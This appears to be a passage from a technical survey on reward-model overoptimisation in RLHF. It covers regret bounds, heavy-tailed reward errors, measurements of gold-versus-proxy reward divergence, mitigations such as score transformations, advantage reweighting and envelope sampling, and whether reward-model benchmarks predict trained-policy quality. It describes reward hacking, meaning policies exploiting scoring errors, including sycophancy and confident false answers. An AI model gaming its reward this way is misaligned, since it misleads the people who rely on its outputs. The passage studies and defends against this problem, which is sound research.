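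Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, bound the regret in the penalised objective $J$, and their bound brings coverage back in. Let $r_t$ slide from the learned scores at $t=0$ to the true rewards at $t=1$, and let $\pi_t$ be the optimal policy for $r_t$. One can write the regret exactly as

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_r) = \frac1\beta\int_0^1 (1-t)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(e)\,dt.$$

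Suppose developers know the variance of the error only on responses from some distribution $\rho$. If no $\pi_t$ writes any response more than $C_\infty$ times as often as $\rho$ does, then $\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(e)\le C_\infty\mathrm{Var}_\rho(e)$, and the integral gives their result:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_r) \le \frac{C_\infty}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_\rho(e).$$

For fixed coverage, halving every error cuts this bound to a quarter, but only halves the bound for unregularised selection. A weaker penalty raises the bound by increasing both $1/\beta$ and $C_\infty$. With $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy as $\rho$, the example has $C_\infty\approx 5{,}600$ and an error variance of 0.01. The bound is then 28, and the actual regret is 4.8, most of which is the policy's penalty for moving so far from the reference policy.

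### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether more optimisation eventually ruins the result depends largely on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose first that a response's score is the sum of its true reward and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A response with score $s$ then has an average true reward of $s/2$. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 responses gives an average true reward of 1.77, and choosing from 10,000 gives 2.72. Drawing more candidates always raises the average true reward in this case, even though error accounts for half of the chosen response's score on average.

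If the errors have a heavy tail, the chance of an error above $t$ falls only as a power of $t$, for example as $1/t^2$. The largest of 10,000 errors is then typically around 100, and the next largest is often tens of points smaller. True rewards differ by only a few points, so the candidate with the largest error is nearly always selected, and its true reward is no better than a random candidate's. As $N$ grows, the average true reward first rises and then falls back to its starting value.

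A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. If a policy moves a small probability $q$ onto responses with errors above $t$, its average score rises by at least about $qt$. The KL divergence is roughly

$$q\log\frac{q}{P(e>t)}.$$

With the $1/t^2$ tail, $q = 0.01$ and $t = 10{,}000$, the average score rises by at least 100 at a KL divergence of about 0.13, while the average true reward stays the same. Making $q$ smaller and $t$ larger can raise the score without limit while the divergence approaches zero. With normally distributed errors, $P(e>t)$ shrinks like $e^{-t^2/2}$, so the divergence is about $qt^2/2$ and outweighs the gain of $qt$ once $t$ is large. Exponential tails are the boundary case. If $P(e>t) = e^{-t}$, the gain and the divergence are both about $qt$, so the penalty limits the gain only if $\beta$ is greater than 1.

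Real systems produce texts of limited length, so their scores have a maximum. In practice, the outcome depends on whether large errors become rare faster than optimisation can find them. Developers can't determine this by sampling from the reference policy, because 10,000 samples will usually miss a type of response that makes up one in a million, and reinforcement learning can make such responses common. Errors in a real reward model are also unlikely to be independent of response quality. If overrated responses tend to be worse than average, as false but confident answers would be, the true reward can fall below its starting point instead of returning to it.

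### Measurements of overoptimisation

The standard experiment comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). People can't judge enough responses to track true quality throughout training, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judge with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

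The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$ as the measure of distance, simple curves fitted the change in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and vary with the size of the reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Overoptimisation was worse when the reward model was trained on fewer comparisons. The design measures disagreement between two reward models, so it can't detect any flaw that the gold model shares with the smaller ones.

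Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that distance from the reference policy doesn't alone determine how vulnerable a method is, although developers may read these curves as showing that distance causes the harm. The KL divergence of best-of-N is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.4 for $N = 10$, and best-of-10 picks the bad response in the example 0.1% of the time. A policy that moves 10% of its probability onto that response has a divergence of only 0.6, so it is closer to the reference policy but does about 100 times as much harm. Wahi also reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found several possible shapes for the curve of true reward under selection, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

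Wahi describes a milder failure in a production system, where an automatic process revised a language model's prompt to raise its score from a judge. The process didn't train the model's parameters. After one revision adopted vocabulary that the judge rewarded, the share of responses that passed the judge's check on reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. Such a failure is probably harder to notice than a peak and a decline.

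Recent experiments also show how efficiently each method raises the learned score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest average score that any policy could reach at a given KL divergence, for a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model and a 7-billion-parameter model trained for safety. Best-of-N, with $N$ up to 10,000, came close to this limit throughout. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings. The same reward model supplied both the training signal and the evaluation, so the results don't show which method gives better answers, and a method that raises the learned score efficiently will also be efficient at exploiting its errors.

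### Transforming the scores for best-of-N

If developers know how they will use a policy, they can change the scores to suit that use. *InfAlign* considers a policy that will run under best-of-N, so that users see only the best of several responses. Ordinary training improves the average response rather than the best of the group. The paper proves that for any such procedure, KL-regularised training on some transformation of the scores maximises the resulting win rate, subject to a KL penalty.

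The method starts from ranks, which make training independent of the size of the scores. For each training prompt, the researchers sampled 100 responses from the reference policy and defined a new response's rank $u$ as the share of these it beats. They then trained on $e^{10u}$. Moving from rank 0.90 to 0.99 raises this reward 134 times as much as moving from 0.41 to 0.50, so training concentrates on producing excellent responses and gives little weight to improvements in the middle. To protect against an attacker who samples repeatedly and keeps the worst response, they trained on $-e^{-10u}$ instead, which concentrates training on avoiding the lowest-ranked responses.

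Ranks also limit the damage from a single large error. In the example, the bad response would have a rank of about 1, the same as the best genuine responses. Training on the plain rank with $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply its probability by about 10, from 0.01% to 0.1%. Training on the raw scores raised it to 56% at $\beta = 1$, although that setting favours good responses over poor ones much less strongly. But the bad response still ranks first, so a transformation that emphasises the top ranks restores some of its advantage. With 100 samples per prompt, the method can't distinguish a response in the top 1% from one in the top 0.1%.

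*InfAlign* tested the method with PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts and on summaries of Reddit posts. With four samples per prompt, the method raised the best-of-N win rate over the strongest competing method by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries. Against an attacker who keeps the worst response, the gain was up to 5%. The winners were chosen by a larger reward model, which was trained on the same preference datasets as the reward model used in training and agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. Some of the gains may therefore come from exploiting errors that both reward models learned from those datasets.

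### Weighting errors by the policies that will meet them

Another remedy is to change what counts as a small error when fitting the reward model. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, develop the idea for simulators, in which developers train a policy before using it in the real world. A simulator that predicts well on average can still have one flaw that the policy learns to exploit. They therefore choose the simulator whose worst error in evaluating any policy is smallest:

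$$\min_{\widehat M}\,\max_{\pi}\,\big|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\widehat M)\big|,$$

where $V_\pi(M)$ is the policy's value in the real world and $V_\pi(\widehat M)$ its value in the simulator. This is a game between a simulator and an adversarial policy. Dann and colleagues show that one can find the adversary by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a measure of the simulator's local error as the reward, and then collect data where that policy goes.

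Applied to a reward model, the same objective would measure the largest average error that any allowed policy can reach. If a policy may write each response up to $M$ times as often as the reference policy does, its average error is largest when it spreads its probability over the most overrated $1/M$ of responses. In the example, this error is 0.001 at $M = 1$, 0.1 at $M = 100$ and 10 at $M = 10{,}000$, while mean squared error is 0.01 in all three cases. Dann and colleagues present reward hacking in RLHF as an application of their framework, but their experiments are on continuous control tasks, where the method reduced prediction error in the regions relevant to policies by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

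For language models, a more direct approach is to reweight the comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method by Ackermann and colleagues (2025) that uses importance weights to fit the reward model to the current policy's responses instead of the original policy's. As with NormBT, the weights matter only when the model or the data are limited. Reweighting also can't correct an error on a response that no judge has seen, because there are no comparisons of that response to reweight.

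Ono and colleagues leave the reward model alone and reduce the influence of its less reliable scores during policy training. In the version of GRPO they use, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. The distance $A_j$ of response $j$ from the average is its advantage, and an error that flips the sign of $A_j$ makes training reinforce a response it should suppress. Let $h_j$ be the reward model's final hidden state for the response and $\bar h$ the average for the group. The smallest change to the weights of the last layer that would flip the sign has length

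$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}.$$

The method multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is a threshold computed from the current batch. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but their hidden states are at distances 1 and 10 from the average. Then $\Delta_j$ is 0.5 for the first and 0.05 for the second. With $\epsilon = 0.04$, the multipliers are 0.92 and 0.20, so the second response has much less influence because its hidden state is further from the average. If $\epsilon$ exceeds $\Delta_j$, the multiplier is negative and the update for that response reverses direction.

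They tested this on summarisation and instruction following with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, using a gold reward model as Gao and colleagues had done. The method had a higher gold win rate in most settings than plain GRPO, an ensemble method and two other defences. However, the multiplier detects only fragile scores, and some wrong scores aren't fragile. A response that the reward model overrates by a wide margin can have a large $\Delta_j$ and keep nearly its full influence.

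Correcting the score of such a response requires a judgment on it or on something similar. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore ask which responses developers should send to expert judges before they optimise. Responses from the reference policy are a poor choice, since in the example an expert would read 10,000 of them on average before finding the bad one. After training on the learned scores with $\beta = 1$, the policy writes it more than half the time. But later policies matter too, because correcting the scores will change which responses the next policy favours.

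Their proposal, envelope sampling, covers all these possibilities at once. It assumes that the true rewards and the corrected scores both lie within a certain distance of the current scores. For each response, it takes the highest probability that training on any reward function in this range would give that response, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. The resulting distribution has the smallest worst-case value of $C_\infty$ of any distribution over responses. Developers can sample from it by drawing responses from the policy trained on the current scores and accepting the less probable ones at a higher rate.

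They prove how large the saving can be in a simple model. A policy can write one good response or any of $K$ bad ones. The bad ones share a total probability $\varepsilon$, and the judge overrates all of them. A label corrects only the response it belongs to. With $K = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, about 1,500 labels from the envelope are enough to correct every bad response with 95% probability. Even with 7,100 labels from the reference policy, enough bad responses almost certainly stay uncorrected that, if the judge's error multiplies their odds by 10,000, the trained policy will still write a bad response at least 92% of the time. A real reward model generalises from each label to similar responses, so both label counts would be smaller in practice, and the gap between them might be smaller too.

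Dandapanthula and colleagues also ran tests with language models on writing clinical notes and a controlled sycophancy task. Correcting the judge with labels on the reference policy's responses left the reward hacking in place, while labels on envelope samples reduced it. They acknowledge that developers usually can't verify the assumption about how far the true rewards are from the current scores. If the judge's errors are larger than assumed, the envelope gives too little probability to the responses that would reveal them.

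## Whether tests of reward models predict the trained policy

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy on its scores and judge the result, but this takes too much compute to do for every candidate. When Malik and colleagues did it for 17 reward models, each run took two days on 16 graphics processors (GPUs), or 768 GPU-hours. Testing a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model on their benchmark took about eight minutes. Developers therefore choose reward models mainly by tests that need little compute. These tests are useful only if the reward models that do well on them also produce good policies.

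### Five kinds of test

| Test | What it measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | How often the reward model orders held-out responses as the judges did | One score per response |
| Best-of-N | How good the highest-scored responses are | N responses per prompt, which all reward models can share, and a way to grade them |
| Calibration | Whether predicted preference probabilities match observed frequencies | Many comparisons, ideally with several judgments per pair |
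| Agreement between systems | Whether average scores rank chatbots as people's votes do | Responses from many chatbots, and the votes |
| Full training run | How good the trained policy is | Hundreds of GPU-hours, and an evaluation of the policy |

Ranking accuracy is the most common test, largely because it needs preference labels but not true rewards. Calibration also requires the model's predicted probabilities to match how often judges agree with it. When a well-calibrated model predicts a preference of 80%, judges choose the favoured response about 80% of the time. A model that predicts 99% for all the same pairs has the same ranking accuracy but is poorly calibrated. The main studies of what predicts the trained policy concentrate on accuracy, so there is little evidence on whether calibration predicts it.

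Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so the tested models are less likely to have trained on them. Five of the areas are factuality, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". In each of these, the reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random scores succeed 25% of the time. A program checks whether responses follow the precise instructions, and Malik and colleagues checked every mathematics example by hand. For factuality, they kept only examples on which two language models agreed.

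The sixth area, called Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score depends partly on whether the reward model scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and partly on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 9, "green" 4 and a wrong answer 3. The order is right, but the two correct answers are 5 points apart, while "green" is only 1 point above the wrong answer. A policy trained on these scores would mostly learn to answer "red".

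### Accuracy and best-of-N

In 2023, Lambert and Calandra described a mismatch between what developers optimise when they fit a reward model and what they want from the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies from 2024, by Ivison, Chen, Wen and their colleagues, in which more accurate reward models didn't necessarily lead to better policies.

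For best-of-N, Malik and colleagues found a much closer relationship across 113 reward models. An open language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 candidate responses to each prompt from seven evaluations covering mathematics, programming, factual recall and instruction following. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the responses it picked, so a linear fit to the benchmark scores explains about three quarters of the variation in quality. Factuality was the most predictive area of the benchmark, and the mathematics questions were especially predictive of results in mathematics and programming. Ties and staying on topic were less predictive, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the seven evaluations not testing those skills.

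A close relationship is unsurprising because picking the best of 16 responses is almost the same task as picking the best of four. The setting also favoured this, since a rare response that the reward model badly overrates seldom appears among only 16 candidates. When Malik and colleagues tried stronger language models, so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model mattered little. The result therefore applies best to moderately capable language models and a small $N$.

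### Seventeen reinforcement learning runs

Malik and colleagues then used PPO to train the same language model separately against each of 17 reward models. They measured each trained policy's average score on nine tasks. The language model averaged 54.1 before PPO, and a DPO model trained on the same preference data as many of the reward models averaged 60.3. The next table groups the PPO runs by the reward model's starting point and training data.

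| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, matching prompts (9 models) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, matching prompts, deliberately poor (3) | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu base, different prompts (2) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct base (3) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first group, a difference of 19 points on the benchmark made almost no difference to the policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The benchmark identified the poor reward models, which Malik and colleagues made by reversing preference labels. So accuracy below some level predicted a bad result, but higher accuracy didn't predict which reward model would be best above that level.

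The last group is more worrying for anyone who chooses a reward model from a leaderboard. These three models had the highest scores on both RewardBench 2 and best-of-16, yet PPO barely improved the policy. The reward models and the policy are distantly related, since Llama Instruct and Tulu derive from the same Llama base model, but their later training differed. The mismatch between scores and PPO results remained when Malik and colleagues reduced the KL penalty weight from 0.05 to 0.0325. Other benchmarks, including the original RewardBench, also failed to predict the PPO results. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

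Malik and colleagues don't establish why lineage matters. Using 977 prompts and responses from eight language models, they found that reward models tend to rank responses from their own base model higher than other reward models do, which may be part of the reason. This shows that a reward model's judgments depend on its origin, but not that this preference slows training. They also reported the best checkpoint of each run. A careful developer using PPO would choose that checkpoint too, but reporting it hides any later decline from overoptimisation, so the nine good reward models may differ more in how long a developer can safely train on them.

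### Bias toward particular systems

Accuracy on single pairs can also hide a bias toward one system's style. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used five reward models to score many chatbots' responses to 805 prompts, then compared each chatbot's average score with its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. Higher-rated chatbots generally scored higher, but some scored much higher than their ratings justified. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained with SimPO, which sometimes outscored much stronger chatbots.

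To measure the bias, Zhu and colleagues calculate two win rates for a chatbot against a reference chatbot. The rate $P$ comes from the Elo ratings, and $\hat P$ is the average of $\sigma(s-s_{\text{ref}})$ over prompts, where $s$ and $s_{\text{ref}}$ are the reward model's scores for the two responses. The mismatch degree is

$$\frac{|\hat P - P|}{\max(P,\,1-P)}.$$

A chatbot rated 70 points below the reference should win about 40% of comparisons with it. If a reward model's scores imply a 78% win rate instead, its mismatch is $0.38/0.60 = 0.63$.

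With GPT-4o-mini as the reference, the mismatch for the SimPO model ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 across the five reward models. Reward models with higher benchmark accuracy did not reliably have a smaller mismatch. The one with the largest mismatch was the most accurate of the five on both RM-Bench and the difficult chat questions of RewardBench, and the one with the smallest mismatch was the least accurate on those chat questions. But $\hat P$ depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so a reward model can have a low mismatch partly because its scores are close together, which keeps every predicted win rate near 50%.

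When reward models ranked 228 systems, small models trained with preference optimisation were prominent at the top. Zhu and colleagues suspect that common training methods or shared data explain this. If such models learned to exploit errors that many reward models share, a high average score for a newly trained policy would be weak evidence of its quality.

Their correction adds a constant to the overrated chatbot's scores until $\hat P$ matches $P$, relabels pairs of responses from the two chatbots, and trains the reward model further on the new labels. They call this calibration, although it fits only an average win rate, not the probabilities for individual pairs. The relabeling removed a superficial preference for emojis from the training data. Emojis had appeared 2.4 times as often in chosen responses as in rejected ones, and afterwards appeared 0.6 times as often. The most biased reward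 model improved from 69.9% to 71.5% on RM-Bench.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with DPO on labels from that reward model. On a test of instruction following, training raised the policy's score from 72.1% to 72.3% with the original labels and to 74.5% with the corrected ones. On the strictest version of the test, the gain over the policy before DPO was only 0.9 points. These results are some evidence that reducing the bias helps the trained policy, but they come from one policy and one test.

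### The variance of the scores

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, but the speed of reinforcement learning depends on it. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO repeatedly adjust the policy in the direction that raises its average score. If the policy's likely responses all score nearly the same, no small adjustment changes the average much, so training is slow.

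Suppose the policy can write only two responses, and writes the better one with probability $p = \sigma(\theta_1-\theta_2)$. Training adjusts the numbers $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, called logits. If the better response scores $\Delta$ more than the other, the average score is a constant plus $p\Delta$. Its slope with respect to $\theta_1$ is $p(1-p)\Delta$, and the variance of the scores is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$. The table shows results for training in infinitely small steps with no KL penalty, so the time units matter only for comparing the rows.

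| Starting $p$ | Score gap $\Delta$ | Ranking accuracy | Score variance | Initial slope | Time until $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 100% | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100% | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 61 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 100% | 0.000099 | 0.00099 | 607 |

All four cases have perfect accuracy. Shrinking the gap by a factor of 10 makes training 10 times slower. Starting with a policy that rarely writes the better response slows training almost as much, even with the larger gap. The same reward model can therefore train one policy quickly and another slowly.

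A developer can undo a uniform shrinkage by multiplying all the scores by 10. Normalising the scores in this way doesn't help if a reward model spends its range on responses that the policy hardly ever writes. Consider two scorers that both use the range from 0 to 1:

| Response | Probability under the policy | Accurate scorer | Less accurate scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.495 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair | 0.495 | 0.9 | 0 |
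| Terrible | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 |

The first scorer orders all three pairs correctly, and the second orders only two correctly. But the variance of the scores under the policy is 0.011 for the first and 0.249 for the second, and training with the second initially raises the logit of the good response about eight times as fast. The second scorer misorders two responses, but it scores both far below the good one, so training reduces the probability of both.

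Razin and colleagues prove that this effect isn't limited to small examples. For ordinary language models, the time needed to raise the average of any reward by a fixed amount is at least on the order of $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the average variance of the learned scores over the initial policy's responses. Dividing every gap by 10 divides $v$ by 100, which raises this lower limit by a factor of about 4.6. In the table, the time rose by a factor of 10, which is consistent with the limit. A small initial slope isn't enough to prove the result, because the slope could grow quickly once training starts. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives are also small.

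Two further theorems apply to policies that can set the probability of each response separately. The first shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can do it quickly. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above all the others and ranks the rest wrongly. The second theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy. If each model gives a much higher score to a different good response, each works well only for policies that already produce that response reasonably often.

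### Tests of the variance explanation

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models from the same starting point, varying only the share of comparisons that used the policy's own responses. They made a sixth by reducing the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale before measuring variance.

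| Reward model | Score variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, reduced gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

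After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The model with reduced gaps improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell. Policies trained with the more accurate models also typically reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence.

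The negative correlations with accuracy are due in large part to the deliberately flattened model. The five ordinary reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own responses. The experiment therefore confirms that a policy can improve slowly when trained with a flat reward model, but it can't show whether variance or accuracy explains the differences in improvement among the ordinary ones. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with improvement.

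A second experiment used four public reward models and several policies. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned. But it didn't raise true reward the most, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model differed between policies. Variance thus determines how fast training changes the policy, and accuracy affects whether the change is an improvement.

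### Harmful, harmless and beneficial errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, look at individual scoring errors instead of the overall variance. In their simplest setting, the logit of each response $y$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score. A response therefore gains ground only if it scores above the average, and it gains slowly if the policy rarely writes it.

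An error is usually harmless if the mistaken score is below the initial average, because training makes that response less likely whatever its exact score. The exception is when the response is truly the best one. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes is also harmless, but only for a while. An earlier example had a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a reward model scored 10. If the only alternative scores 0.5, the formula implies that the bad response takes about 530 time units to reach a probability of one half, compared with 6.6 units for ordinary learning in the first row of the earlier table. The theorem has the same limitation, since the probability it allows for such responses shrinks exponentially with training time. It is therefore consistent with the finding that rare errors can dominate the fully optimised policy.

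Surprisingly, some reward errors are beneficial. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with five possible responses, including an excellent but rare one and a mediocre but common one. The table gives the initial rates of change, first with the true rewards and then with the mediocre response wrongly scored −1.

| Response | Probability | True reward | Rate with true rewards | Rate with the error |
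|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each of three bad ones | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the logit of the mediocre response initially grows eight times as fast as that of the best one. The policy soon writes the mediocre response almost every time, and its rewards then vary so little that it learns slowly. With the error, it moves directly to the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start. They also show that the delay depends on how the policy represents the responses. If it represents the mediocre response and the best one similarly, reinforcing the mediocre one may make both more likely.

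Harmful errors include scoring a bad response above the best one. Giving a bad response a middling score can also do harm if the policy produces that response more often than the best one, because the policy may likewise get stuck producing it.

These theorems assume a single prompt, a simple policy and exact gradients, so Shang and colleagues also tested the idea with language models. They added two constraints to prompts and used GRPO to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters. When one constraint was much easier than the other, a reward of 0.5 for meeting each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. When only responses that met both were rewarded, the policy learned both constraints in roughly half the runs of the main experiment and neither in the rest. Withholding credit from mediocre responses is therefore risky when the policy seldom writes a good one.

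### Harm-aware accuracy

Developers don't know the true rewards, so they can't classify every error, but they can recognise some that are probably harmless. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy counts a pair as correct if

$$r(y^r) < \max\{r(y^c),\,\bar r\},$$

where $y^c$ is the preferred response, $y^r$ is the rejected one, and $\bar r$ is the average score of the policy's own responses to the prompt. Suppose this average is 3. If the preferred response scores 1 and the rejected one 2, the order is wrong but the measure forgives it, because training won't reinforce either response. If the rejected one scores 4, it counts as an error. Computing $\bar r$ means sampling from the policy, and Shang and colleagues used 10 responses per prompt, which costs little compared with a training run.

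They trained four policies with each of 13 reward models, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. Their tabulated results give these rank correlations between each measure and the gain in true reward. The last two columns give the share of the largest available gain that a developer would lose by choosing the reward model that scores highest on each measure.

| Policy | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain lost, accuracy | Gain lost, harm-aware |
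|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama 1B Instruct | −0.11 | about 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo 1B SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen 1.7B Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

The improvement is substantial for one policy, modest for another and close to zero for the other two. With 13 reward models, unrelated rankings would produce correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.29, so most of these values are compatible with no relationship. Harm-aware accuracy also ranked the same reward model first for both Llama policies, so the better choices for those policies come from a single change. For Qwen the two measures are nearly identical, probably because an untuned base model writes such poor responses that almost nothing in the dataset scores below the average for those responses. Giving more weight to responses that the policy is likely to write didn't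 consistently help.

A measure that ignores the policy can miss large differences in how a reward model affects different policies. One of the 13 reward models ordered 82.8% of the pairs correctly, which was about average. Training with it improved OLMo more than training with any other reward model did, but made Llama 1B so much worse that a GPT model preferred the trained policy to the untrained one in only 0.9% of comparisons. The reward model's harm-aware accuracy of 85% was not a clear sign of this decline either.

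How well a test predicts the gain also depends on its prompts. When Shang and colleagues computed both measures on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, both correlated negatively with the gain. The reward model with the highest published score on that benchmark gave Llama 3B the second-smallest gain, and the one with the lowest score gave it the second-largest.

### Confounds in the correlations

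The correlation between test scores and policy quality was strong for best-of-N and weak for reinforcement learning, partly because of which reward models were tested. A correlation tends to be higher when the models vary more in quality. The 113 that Malik and colleagues tested with best-of-N varied widely, while the 13 that Shang and colleagues used for reinforcement learning all had accuracies between 77.8% and 86.4% on the training prompts. This selection can't explain the whole difference, because the nine good reward models in the PPO experiment had a wide range of scores on RewardBench 2 and still produced equally good policies.

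Larger reward models generally did better on RewardBench 2, and they may also choose better responses for reasons that the benchmark doesn't measure. The overall correlation of 0.87 may therefore partly reflect model size, and it doesn't show a developer limited to 8-billion-parameter reward models how well accuracy predicts results within that size.

The effect of lineage is less general than the PPO runs suggest. In the experiments of Shang and colleagues, a Llama policy trained with a Gemma-based reward model had the second-largest gain, and the highest win rate when a GPT model was the judge. The policy trained with the most accurate of the 13 reward models had the lowest win rate under that judge. But Malik and colleagues measured performance on nine tasks, many of which have definite answers, while Shang and colleagues had another model rate general response quality. A reward model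 from a different family may improve the style of a policy's answers without helping it solve problems.

The two groups also trained differently. If reward models differ in the scale of their scores, a fixed KL penalty weight keeps some policies closer to the reference model than others. Shang and colleagues avoided this by dividing the scores in each training batch by their standard deviation. But the policy learns which response to prefer only from score differences within a prompt, and the scores in a batch may vary mostly between prompts. If the standard deviation is 3 between prompts and 1 among responses to the same prompt, dividing by the overall standard deviation leaves only about 0.32 within each prompt. The standard version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each prompt, which should make training less sensitive to how much the scores vary there. Razin and colleagues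 nevertheless report that the implications of their theory also hold for GRPO.

To separate these influences, researchers could train many reward models of the same size from the policy's starting checkpoint and choose pairs that are equally accurate on the policy's responses but whose scores differ in variance. They could then normalise the scores within each prompt and train a policy with each model. If the difference in true reward disappeared, developers could correct for low variance by rescaling the scores and go back to choosing reward models by their accuracy on their own policy's responses.
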